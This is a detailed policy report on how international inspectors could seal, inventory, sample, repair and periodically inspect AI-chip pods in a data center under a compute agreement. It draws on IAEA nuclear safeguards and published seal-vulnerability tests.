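The metal cap seal, which the IAEA has used since the 1960s, holds the ends of a wire inside a copper and brass cap. The IAEA's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, explains that random scratches and smears of solder on the inside surface identify each seal. An inspector cuts off the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with a photograph taken before installation. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the materials cost perhaps a dollar and that about two staff do the examinations. If those two handle the roughly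 17,000 seals that the agency verified in 2021, each seal gets about 12 minutes of staff time. The result arrives well after the visit, and every check requires a new seal.

The agency's field-verifiable passive seal avoids the trip because inspectors can check it on site. As Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect*, the inspector attaches it without tools and takes three reference photographs using a special reader with its own lens and light. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures. The seal needs no battery or maintenance and is gradually replacing the metal cap.

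In a Cobra seal, the loop is a bundle of plastic fibers. Closing the seal fixes the fiber ends in a random pattern, which the inspector photographs while shining light through the loop. Each seal costs about $100. Another design replaces an ordinary bolt on a container lid with one that contains randomly arranged metal discs and a part that breaks on removal. Inspectors read this bolt with ultrasound. The IAEA uses such bolts mainly under water, but a similar bolt might suit pod panels that technicians rarely need to open.

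Electronic seals can also show when an opening happened. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends light through a fiber about eight times a second and records the date, time and length of any interruption. If someone opens its housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it needs to produce a valid reading. The fiber can be more than a kilometer long, so one loop could pass through every door and removable panel of a pod. Up to 32 of these seals can share a connection, so six connections could link one seal from each of the 175 pods. The main batteries last two years, but the seal can run on outside power instead. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each.

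A newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace that system and was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The IAEA has also finished designing a wireless version, though a host trying to block stray radio signals would presumably want the wired one. In the year to June 2025, the agency's electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems failed in fewer than one in a thousand uses.

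Randomly placed particles can mark a whole surface, not just a seal. Newer Cobra seals have reflective flakes molded into the body in a pattern that the manufacturer cannot deliberately repeat. MIRI suggests embedding the electronics of monitoring devices in clear resin full of such particles and recording the particles' exact positions. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have made prototype seals and enclosures from colored beads that turn brown where air gets in. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the stain can appear within an hour and is obvious within a day. It cannot be reversed, and on an enclosure it may show where the damage began.

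A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny manufacturing differences into an electronic identity. An enclosure could have a conductive mesh inside its walls, with circuits that measure the mesh's electrical properties and derive a secret key from them. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the enclosure can no longer produce the key or sign a statement that it is intact. Sandia's SecuritySeal applies the idea to an adhesive film. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) reports that lifting or sliding the film alters its electrical resistance, which changes the response a remote reader receives. The prototype was slightly larger than a credit card and would fit on a truck or cargo container, according to CBRNE Central.

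PUF enclosures need no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Faster sensors could disable the chips as soon as they detected an intrusion, but a false alarm might then destroy working hardware. The pods at the example site are therefore only tamper-evident.

Apart from the estimate for the metal cap, the times below are rough guesses and leave out the walk between pods.

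| Seal | Where inspectors read it | Time per check | Reuse | What the host could learn or forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Headquarters, after removal | About 12 minutes, plus transport | None | The identifying marks are inside, out of the host's sight |
| Field-verifiable passive | On site, with a photographic reader | A few minutes | Stays on after a check | The host can study the exterior for years |
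| Fiber-optic (Cobra) | On site, with a light and camera | A few minutes | Stays on after a check | The host could record the pattern but would have to reproduce it |
| Electronic | On site or remotely | Seconds | Can be closed again after a permitted opening | Stolen keys would allow false readings |
| Random-particle marking | On site, from photographs | A few minutes | Lasts as long as the surface is intact | The pattern is visible but hard to copy |
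| Enclosure with a PUF | Electronically | Seconds | Depends on whether the door cuts the mesh | The host could forge readings if it extracted the key |

Inspectors have to check the container as well as the seal. The IAEA handbook describes a laser scanner that maps a container's dents and pits in three dimensions. Inspectors compare the map with an earlier one to find places where someone has cut the wall and rewelded it. They used the scanner on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024. Sheet-metal pods have many more joints than casks, so the parties should weld as many of these joints as they can and leave every panel visible from outside.

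### What the vulnerability tests found

Roger Johnston led teams at the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories that spent nearly two decades trying to defeat seals. Defeating a seal means opening it and resealing it, with the original or a copy, without being detected, so cutting one off does not count.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 79 seals without electronics and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all of them. After 15 years of work, the team had analyzed hundreds of seals, including sophisticated electronic ones, and the laboratory reported that every one could be defeated with tools and supplies available to almost anyone.

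*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gives the most detailed figures, covering 244 designs. One person using low-tech methods needed a median of 43 seconds per attack.

| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out an attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Added cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
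| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Neither a higher price nor more advanced technology made the seals much better. Unit prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second to the time an attack took. Price accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack time (correlation 0.10).

About 19% of the designs, or roughly 46, had some role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston and Warner do not give separate results for that group, so the median may mostly reflect cheap commercial products. The tests also predate the field-verifiable seal and the latest electronic one. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorizes. These are reasons to expect its current seals to do better than the median, but they don't show that the seals would withstand an attack by a state. Johnston's teams were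 small and used simple tools, while a state could have a laboratory work on one design for years. Johnston (2006) also warns in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their own seals are to defeat.

Inspectors contributed to the failures. In one test, 71 specialists in tamper detection did no better than chance at telling which consumer packages a college student had tampered with. Johnston and Warner say that most attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, but that the people who install and check seals must know what to look for and practice on real examples. The custodians at the example site should therefore train inspectors with real defeated seals as well as pictures of intact ones.

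Better designs may also help. An ordinary seal stores evidence of an opening, which an intruder can try to hide. Johnston and Warner propose "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret from the start and erase it on opening, so an intruder would have to restore the erased secret to hide the opening. The IAEA's electronic seals work on a similar principle when someone breaks into their housing. Johnston and Warner also suggest replacing alarms, which an intruder can block, with a regular "all OK" message whose correct value only the inspectors know. Their designs were prototypes, and they list battery life, key management and false alarms among the unsolved problems.

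### Whether any seal can hold against a state

Cankaya and the flexHEG designers both expect that a capable state could defeat a single enclosure, but they disagree about how much protection seals still provide. In Cankaya's system, inspectors check seals, if there are any, only in occasional random samples. Continuous monitoring instead covers the people who enter the building, the devices they touch and the instruments' cabling.

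Petrie and Aarne give the enclosure a larger role. They note that four devices hold the top rating for physical security under the American FIPS 140 standard, and that nobody has publicly broken any of them. But researchers did break an older IBM device, and Petrie and Aarne concede that states can likely compromise the best enclosures available today. Their argument is that even if a state can open one enclosure unnoticed, it would probably have difficulty doing so for a large share of the chips in a data center.

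How much this helps depends on the size of the enclosure. Suppose the host wants to use 5,760 chips secretly, and each opening carries the same small, independent risk of discovery.

| Boundary | Openings needed | Chance of discovery at 1% per opening | Chance of discovery at 0.1% per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 1,440 | Over 99.9% | 76% |
| Rack | 80 | 55% | 7.7% |
| Pod | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |

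The argument is convincing for trays but weak for pods. Trays would also take an intruder much longer. If each foreign seal took Johnston and Warner's median of 43 seconds to defeat, the rival's and the secretariat's seals would take about 34 hours for 1,440 trays and about 14 minutes for ten pods. As before, the risks are also unlikely to be independent. For pod-sized enclosures, Cankaya's reliance on monitoring therefore seems safer, and the agreement should not depend on seals alone.

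The IAEA already follows a similar rule for nuclear material that is hard to reach. It often covers each plausible removal route with two devices, such as two kinds of seal or a seal and a camera, chosen so that no single fault or trick can defeat both. Each pod at the example site could carry an electronic fiber-loop seal from the secretariat, a field-verifiable passive seal from the rival and whatever seal the host prefers, with cameras covering all three. At $3,000 apiece, the 175 electronic seals would cost $525,000.

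Weak seals still have some uses. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) observes that measures with little security can put off some attackers for a while, and that in treaty monitoring they can encourage openness and trust. The custodians could accept a weak seal for these benefits as long as they did not count it as a strong one when deciding how often to inspect. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001), Johnston found that few seals had been designed with disarmament in mind. Few are probably designed for AI hardware today, so it would be sensible to start a program early to design seals for data centers and try to defeat them.

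### How both sides come to trust the same seal and reader

Each side has reason to distrust a seal that the other supplies. The host may suspect a hidden recorder, and the inspecting party may fear a deliberate weakness that the host can exploit. Seal readers raise the same problem, since a rigged one could approve a broken seal, or photograph the host's cabling while appearing to photograph the seal. An R&D World article on nuclear warhead inspection describes how hard it is for a monitoring party to trust a measurement when it has lost control of much of the process.

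Joint design can prevent some of these disputes. The custodians would first agree on what the seal must do, how large it may be and what data it may send. Engineers from all sides would then try to defeat the prototypes. Enders, Baird and colleagues explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and ease of use so that its replacement for the metal cap seal would also be acceptable to the inspectorates it shares seals with.

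The seal specification should be public. The host will have the seals in its building for years and can study them, so a seal that depends on a secret design will not stay secure for long. A seal's security should come from something unique to each unit, such as a random pattern or a key. Publishing the requirements also lets outsiders propose alternatives. The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* invited better passive loop seals. Sandia's researchers based their color-changing design on the agency's list of requirements, even though the agency was not their customer.

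A public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the parties compare the design of a monitoring processor with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The same method works for seals. Suppose the secretariat delivers 250 electronic seals for the 175 pods, and the host draws 75 at random to take apart. If ten of the 250 contain a hidden transmitter, the host has a 97% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the batch were slightly larger, the rival could draw its own sample too. At $3,000 each, the host's 75 seals would cost $225,000.

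The supplier has to deliver the whole batch of seals before the draw, or it could send clean units for dismantling and doctored ones for use. The remaining seals then need to stay under joint guard until installation. Each seal should generate its keys only after the draw, so that the host learns how the design works without learning any secret that protects a pod.

Random selection is much less effective against a single doctored seal, which the host would find only 30% of the time even if its laboratory never missed a fault. That case needs other limits. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could physically restrict monitoring devices to an agreed amount and type of data. A seal that can send only a few bytes a day, through a cable the host can watch, would be of little use for stealing a model.

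Digital signatures make it easier to share the readings. The IAEA's current-generation surveillance cameras have a sealed core that signs images with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the images but cannot forge new ones. According to the agency's handbook, this lets other inspectorates and states use the cameras jointly without extra security measures. An electronic seal could sign its log in the same way. But *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) argues that seals and standard encryption do not adequately protect safeguards data. Inspectors should therefore check the seal's log against camera recordings and the host's repair records, even when the signature is valid.

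An insider can also defeat a well-designed seal. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, claims that the IAEA does no meaningful background checks on its inspectors, which would make this easier. Having staff from two custodians at every reading would reduce that risk.

The host could pick a seal reader at random from several identical units just before a round of checks and keep another to dismantle. Between visits, the chosen reader would stay in a box under all three custodians' seals. Before each round, the inspectors could try it on a few test seals, some intact and some that a colleague had secretly opened and closed again. If the reader showed the opened seals as intact, the inspectors could not rely on it to check the pods.

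## Applying seals, keeping records and opening enclosures for repair

Once the custodians of the example site trust their seals and readers, they can carry out the baseline inspection and close the pods.

### The first closing

The host should run new machines for several weeks before anyone seals them, because weak parts tend to fail early. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose operators cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. They also screen out bad machines before large training runs. Without this trial run, technicians might have to reopen many pods within days of sealing them.

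The host then declares in writing what each pod contains. In one common design, described by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a 72-chip rack holds 18 compute trays with four AI chips each and nine trays of switches that connect them. A pod of eight such racks has 144 compute trays and 72 switch trays. The declaration would list the serial number of every tray and chip, the firmware versions, and every cable, pipe and duct that crosses the pod wall. Canadian nuclear operators similarly give inspectors a list of the items subject to inspection, under *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy*, issued by Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC. Without a written declaration, a host caught with an extra cable could claim it had always been there.

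Inspectors next compare the pod with its drawings. Nuclear inspectors call this design information verification, which NTI describes as checking the design a state has submitted against what inspectors see on site. At a pod, inspectors would follow each cable and pipe from the racks to the wall and confirm that every data line passes through a tap. Otherwise the parties could secure the door but overlook another way in.

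The pod's base needs particular care because nobody can lift eight racks to look underneath. The IAEA solves this problem for heavy fuel containers by putting a seal between the container and an immovable object. As long as the seal is intact, inspectors know the container hasn't moved and don't need to examine its underside again. If a pod were sealed to the floor, inspectors would need to examine its base only once, before the racks go in.

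The strength of the walls is harder to check because, as Aarne and Petrie note, physical defenses are much less suited to formal proof than software or chip logic. They expect that a joint review in which designers justify each choice would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide. That review should happen before anyone builds the pods. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) likewise advises designers to plan for inspection from the start, partly to avoid costly retrofits.

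Inspectors next check the inventory by counting the trays, reading the serial numbers and comparing them with the declaration, which exposes missing and undeclared hardware. Electronic checks can speed this up. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* notes that some chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine products with current security updates. Inspectors could probably check a pod's 576 chips this way within minutes. But anyone who obtained the manufacturer's keys could forge this proof, so inspectors should still look inside.

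A count can also go wrong if the host moves racks from a pod that inspectors have finished to one they haven't reached. During an inventory, the IAEA uses seals and cameras partly to ensure that inspectors verify each item only once. It can also "freeze" material it has not yet measured by isolating it until inspectors are ready. The custodians could likewise put temporary seals on all 175 pods on the first morning. If each team needs one day per pod, four teams would finish in about 44 working days.

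### Taking some of the machines apart

A genuine serial number can sit on an altered board, so inspectors should examine some trays much more closely. If a fraction *q* of the trays is defective or altered and inspectors choose *k* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad tray is approximately

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for checks on computing records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The example site has 25,200 compute trays. If the host has altered 252 of them (1%), a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered tray. Inspectors could weigh, photograph and X-ray all 300 without damaging them.

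Some alterations can be found only by taking the chip apart in a laboratory, which means losing the chip. Nuclear inspectors accept a similar loss, since chemical analysis normally destroys the physical form of a sample. If the host gives up 30 trays, or 120 chips, the sample has a 96% chance of including an altered tray when 10% of all trays are altered, but only a 26% chance when 1% are.

The sample should also cover each kind of hardware. The IAEA glossary advises sampling each subgroup of a mixed group separately, because a sample drawn only from the large items represents only those items. Inspectors would therefore draw compute trays and switch trays in separate lotteries. As with the seals, both draws have to wait until the host has presented all the hardware.

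Even a careful laboratory might miss a well-made alteration. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could make changes that no software update can fix, such as altering a chip's structure at a microscopic level or putting different silicon in the package. The chances of recognizing an altered tray are therefore lower than the percentages above, which are only the chances of drawing one.

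### Closing the door and recording the seals

Someone could swap a tray or leave a device inside between the last check and the closing of the last seal. All three custodians therefore watch the closing, with cameras on both sides of the pod, and count people and tools in and out. The host should send a government official as well as company staff. Canada's regulator, for example, tries to attend every IAEA inspection in the country to check on the operator and make sure the IAEA is keeping to its agreement.

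Each custodian then attaches its seal and records it. According to NEI Magazine, IAEA inspectors who attach a field-verifiable passive seal enter its location and details of its application in the reader's software, which sends them to the agency with the three reference photographs. A record for the example site could contain the following entries, whose details are invented.

| Entry | Example | Error it helps to expose |
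|---|---|---|
| Seal number and images | R-0412, three photographs | A forged or substituted seal |
| Position | Pod 88, north door, upper latch | A genuine seal moved to another door |
| Path of the wire or fiber | Photograph of the whole loop | A loop that misses a removable panel |
| Contents | Inventory list for pod 88, version 1 | A later claim that the pod held something else |
| Time and people present | 14:10 to 14:25, three names | A closing that one custodian did not see |
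| Signatures | One from each custodian | A later denial that the record is correct |

Every party keeps its own signed copy of the log, so no single party can lose or rewrite the record for everyone. The custodians could exchange a hash of the full log each week. If one of them had changed an old entry, that custodian's hash would no longer match the others.

The IAEA's guidance for states distinguishes accounting records, which show how much material is where, from operating records, which help to explain the figures. Safeguards agreements require states to keep both for at least five years. A pod's operating records would include fault reports, repair orders and power readings. A pod may stay in service for longer than five years, so it would be safer to keep its records until some years after the parties dispose of the hardware.

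### How often the machines break

Sealed nuclear material can sit undisturbed for years, but AI hardware needs frequent repairs. The best-known example is Meta's training run for Llama 3, reported in 2024. Lockwood's notes on cluster reliability list 466 interruptions of the run in 54 days, 47 of them planned and 419 unexpected. The run used up to 16,384 chips, so there was about one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 chip-hours.

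Newer figures are no better. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 chips of a later generation. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, it gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes.

The table applies each rate to the example site as if every interruption required someone to open an enclosure. It assumes eight chips per server where the source counts servers rather than chips.

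| Cluster | Chip-hours per interruption | Openings per day at the example site | A given rack opens every | A given pod opens every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 50,000 | 48 | 29 days | 3.6 days |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 39,000 | 62 | 23 days | 2.8 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 29 | 48 days | 6 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 81 | 17 days | 2.2 days |

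At 48 openings a day, the custodians would open and reseal pods about 17,500 times a year, which is about the number of passive seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021 (Wagman, *Field verifiable passive seals*). None of the four rates is known to come from racks of 72 chips, which could be less reliable. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report unreliability and downtime from the backplane, the wiring that joins a rack's trays.

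Counting every interruption as an opening gives an upper bound on openings, because many faults need no hands-on repair. In the Llama 3 run, software bugs caused 54 of the 419 unexpected interruptions. Lablup's operators identified ten of their 17 failures by an error code from the chip's driver. For all ten, the chip maker prescribed restarting the software, resetting the chip or rebooting the machine, each of which an operator can do from outside a sealed pod.

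Other faults occur outside the enclosure. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the Llama 3 interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure in under half an hour. Many of those links and some of the cooling equipment could be outside the pods. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) includes a cooling unit with two pumps that technicians can replace while the unit is running.

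A few machines cause a disproportionate share of the problems. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. At Lablup, three of 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job, though some exclusions were precautionary. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine whose chips dropped out three times in ten months and recommends treating such repetition as a warning. Replacing machines that fail repeatedly the next time their enclosure is opened would prevent several later openings.

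The bound covers only unexpected interruptions. Technicians may also open pods for upgrades, or to replace parts whose failure did not stop any work.

Published figures on physical repairs are scarcer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates are per eight-chip server, a cluster the size of the example site would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day. The calculations below assume 12 tray replacements a day, a quarter of the Llama 3 interruption rate, so each pod would need a new tray about every 15 days.

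### Ways to make repairs manageable

The cheapest remedy is to leave failed trays where they are and replace several at once. Operators already keep spare machines running so that work can move to them quickly. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working machines. The same proportion at the example site would be 1,200 trays, or about seven per pod. These spares would take up nearly 5% of the host's capacity, although they could run less urgent jobs until they were needed.

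Opening each pod every 30 days looks better than opening it every 90 days. On a 30-day schedule, the custodians would open about six pods a day and find an average of two failed trays in each. A failed tray would wait 15 days on average, so about 180 trays, or 0.7% of the site's trays, would be out of action at any time. If failures were independent, a pod somewhere on the site would run out of its seven spares before the next opening only about once every four or five months. A 90-day schedule would reduce the work to about two pods a day, but 2.1% of the trays would be out of action and more than a quarter of the pods would run out of spares between openings.

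Software can reduce the disruption caused by taking a pod offline. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed machine stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job among groups of thousands of chips, each training on different data, so the other groups can continue while one recovers. In their tests on about 98,000 chips, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three. An operator using such a system could schedule pod openings to affect one group at a time.

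Resident inspectors would allow much faster repairs. If an opening takes two hours, 12 separate openings a day would occupy one team around the clock. To avoid a constant queue, each outside custodian would need two people on duty at all times, or about ten staff, assuming, as before, five people per post. With monthly openings, two daytime teams could each open three pods, and each outside custodian would need only three or four people. Some waiting is normal even without seals. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that on Delta, an American supercomputer, resetting a machine after a chip error can take up to 48 hours, including the time for running jobs to finish.

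The host could also open a pod without the other custodians present if they had agreed to this in advance. It would disconnect the pod's data lines, announce the repair and work in front of cameras. The later checks could be modelled on IAEA systems that compare, in near real time, the activities an operator declares with the events safeguards equipment records. If the two match, the system can send the operator clearance for the next step, which at the example site would be reconnecting the pod.

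A technician's body can block a camera's view of a cable, and a camera close enough to see every connection may also reveal the host's designs. After an unaccompanied repair, inspectors should therefore compare the interior with the baseline photographs before the pod goes back online.

Letting the operator handle the seals would save still more inspector time. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, examined this for a planned Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel. Casks would leave one plant and arrive at the repository almost daily for decades. The IAEA sometimes allows operators to attach seals or remove them, but not both, so inspectors would have to be present continuously at either the plant or the repository.

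An operator should not both attach and remove the same seal, because it could leave the container open for hours and then present a perfect seal. If an inspector attaches the seal and the operator removes it, the inspector can examine the removed seal later. If the operator attaches it, an inspector can examine it in place before anyone removes it. *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators* (Mangan, Drayer and colleagues, 1990) adds that a seal handled by operators should record when it opens and closes, and that inspectors must be able to tell that the seal on camera belongs to the declared container. Otherwise, the operator could stage an opening with a dummy container while opening the real one out of view.

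For a data center, the rule should let the host detach seals but never attach them. If a switch failed at night and disabled a whole rack, the host could use its advance permission to detach the seals on camera and replace the switch tray before morning. The pod would stay disconnected until inspectors had checked the removed seals and the interior and attached new seals. At the example site, ordinary tray failures would be repaired during monthly openings with all three custodians present.

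### Following one failed chip

Suppose a chip in tray 11 of rack 3 in pod 88 starts reporting memory errors. The host resets it twice, but the errors return, so the operating software moves the work to a spare tray. The host files a repair notice with the tray's serial number, the fault and the serial number of the proposed replacement. Tray 11 then sits idle until the pod's next monthly opening.

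On the day of the repair, the custodians examine the seals, their loops and the pod walls before they touch anything, because opening the pod destroys some of the evidence. A technician could accidentally scratch a panel, for example, and nobody could then tell whether an older scratch had been there. The host then disconnects the data lines and shuts off the power, and its technician pulls out the tray while inspectors check the serial number. Removing the tray takes out four chips, three of which probably still work.

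The replacement comes from a locked on-site store of spares. Inspectors have already checked these spares the same way they checked the original hardware, including closely examining a random sample, and all three custodians have sealed the store. Without this store, someone could use any repair to slip an altered machine into a pod that had already passed inspection.

Before closing the pod, inspectors photograph the interior and compare the photographs with the earlier ones. An electronic roll call confirms that the expected chips are present. All three custodians then attach their seals, sign a new record and update the inventory list to version 2.

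The old tray also needs careful handling, because at 12 trays a day the host would remove 17,520 chips a year, enough to fill 30 pods. About three-quarters of those chips would probably still work, so a host that could take them away freely could build a hidden data center without defeating any seals.

The technician therefore puts tray 11 into a box, which the custodians seal before it leaves the room. The box should travel as short a distance as possible. Smartt, Finch and Haddal found in *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks* that current casks could not guarantee their own integrity during shipment and that inspectors had no verifiable way to maintain continuity of knowledge of the contents. Storing the box in the same building avoids much of this problem, because cameras can follow it from the pod to the shelf.

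From there, the tray can go to a repair workshop or be destroyed. According to SemiAnalysis, the four chips sit on two boards, so a technician in a jointly monitored workshop could replace the faulty board and return the tray to the store of spares. Vendors that insist on doing repairs themselves could send staff to the workshop. If a board had to go back to the factory, the inventory would list it as off site until it returned and inspectors checked it.

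A faulty board may hold the host's secrets. The host should be allowed to erase or destroy any storage drives before other parties handle the equipment, as long as inspectors can see that it is destroying nothing else. To destroy a chip, the custodians would match its serial number to the record and watch a machine shred it. They should first send a few randomly chosen chips to a laboratory, in case the host is shredding fakes and keeping the real chips.

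The whole process has to balance. IAEA rules require accounting records to show every change in inventory, so that inspectors can work out at any time how much material a site should have. For the example site, the equivalent is

chips received = chips in pods + spares + removed chips in custody + chips destroyed.

Suppose the host received 110,000 chips, installed 100,800 in pods and stored 9,200 as spares. After the host has replaced 1,080 trays containing 4,320 chips, the pods still hold 100,800 chips and 4,880 spares remain. If the custodians have destroyed 3,000 of the removed chips, the store of removed parts should contain the other 1,320. A shortage there is a reason to investigate even if every seal in the building is intact.

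### Fires, leaks and other emergencies

In a fire, people may need to open a pod before anyone can obtain consent, so the agreement should let them break the seals at once if lives are in danger. The IAEA's glossary lists seals broken in an emergency among the events that must be reported to the agency by the fastest means available, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Canadian operators may break a seal only at their regulator's request and must report any breakage.

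Good design can make emergency openings rare. Each pod could have smoke and moisture detectors and a fire-suppression system inside, with coolant valves and power switches outside. The host could then stop most leaks and electrical faults without opening the pod. The electronic seal and the cameras need a separate power supply so that they keep recording when the pod's power is cut.

If coolant is leaking onto neighboring racks and the valves have not stopped it, the host calls the secretariat's duty inspector, who can usually give the second consent required for an emergency. If nobody answers within an agreed time, perhaps ten minutes, the host opens the pod on camera and immediately notifies the other custodians. Technicians should do only what is needed to end the danger. They keep the broken seals and leave damaged parts in place if that is safe.

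After an emergency opening, the custodians put temporary seals on the pod. It stays disconnected under the 72-hour rule while they compare the contents with the last inventory list, the images with the baseline and the seal's log with the host's account. Any trays that technicians removed go into the same sealed store as other removed trays. If the host cannot explain the opening, the anomaly procedure applies.

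A dishonest host could fake a leak to get inside. The later examination limits what it could gain, since inspectors would probably notice a new cable or a missing tray, but it might have time to copy or alter something small. The custodians should therefore keep count of emergencies. In the job on about 32,000 chips at Meta, cooling problems caused only 2 of 678 interruptions. At the same rate, the example site would have one such interruption about every 12 days, and few of those would require an emergency opening. A host that reported an urgent leak every other night would need to explain why, even though two events are too few for a precise forecast and liquid-cooled racks may have more leaks.

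## Setting how often and how many enclosures are inspected

The custodians of the example site open each pod about once a month for repairs, and can check the seals and look over the eight racks during these visits. A close examination takes much longer, because inspectors have to pull out trays, trace cables and compare what they find with the baseline photographs, so they can do it for only some of the racks. How many racks they need to examine and how soon they must return depend on how much hidden work would amount to a serious violation and how fast the host could finish it. The IAEA has long considered the same two factors for uranium and plutonium.

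### From bomb material to inspection dates

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in processing.

The IAEA also estimates a conversion time for each material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency derived its timeliness goals from these estimates, and its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists the goals.

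| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are for a state that has already built and tested every plant it needs and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They don't include the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

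The one-month goal is a compromise. A state that took finished metal the day after an inspection could make its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. The agency presumably thought it could not ask for more than monthly visits to every store of such metal.

A timeliness goal also doesn't guarantee access. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that its highly enriched uranium was due for a check under the one-month goal. By November, the agency had gone five months without access, which made the check "long overdue", according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten and a half significant quantities.

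The agency also decides how thoroughly to inspect. It sets the chance of detecting a diversion at 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. From the late 1980s it applied these levels through a uniform set of rules, the Safeguards Criteria. Two reactors of the same type holding the same fuel got the same inspections, regardless of their countries' other nuclear capabilities.

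State-level plans loosened that rule. For each country, the agency now works out the technically plausible routes to bomb material, such as taking used fuel from a reactor and secretly extracting the plutonium. It ranks the steps in these routes by how important they are to detect, then chooses how often and how intensively to check for each. A country with no means of extracting plutonium may therefore need fewer visits to its used fuel. The agency considers six factors, including the country's technical abilities, its cooperation and the quality of its own accounting, and says it does not take politics into account.

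By 2014 the IAEA had tailored plans for 53 states. Those states held 75% of the nuclear material under safeguards but used about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, with only basic agreements, held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. Some of that difference must come from scale, since even a small country needs a visit, but the IAEA also credits the tailored plans with savings.

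Rivals signing a first AI agreement would probably be better off with something like the old uniform rules. Tailoring inspections to each country requires a secretariat to judge how cooperative and how capable that country is, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept an unfavorable judgment from a new organization. Uniform rules waste some effort, but each side can check that the other is getting the same treatment.

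### What would count as a significant quantity of computing

No single number of chips can serve as a threshold for inspections, as 8 kilograms of plutonium does in nuclear safeguards. Aarne and Petrie point out that secretly developing a powerful model would require tampering with many chips, while a few might be enough to fine-tune or run one in a forbidden way. Smuggling a model out of the monitored system might take only one compromised device. Inspectors who examine a sample of racks therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting secret development of a powerful model, but very little chance of detecting a device used for smuggling.

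Secret training is naturally measured in chip-hours. The threshold used earlier is 10^25 operations. If we again assume that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. The whole example site could supply that in 28 hours.

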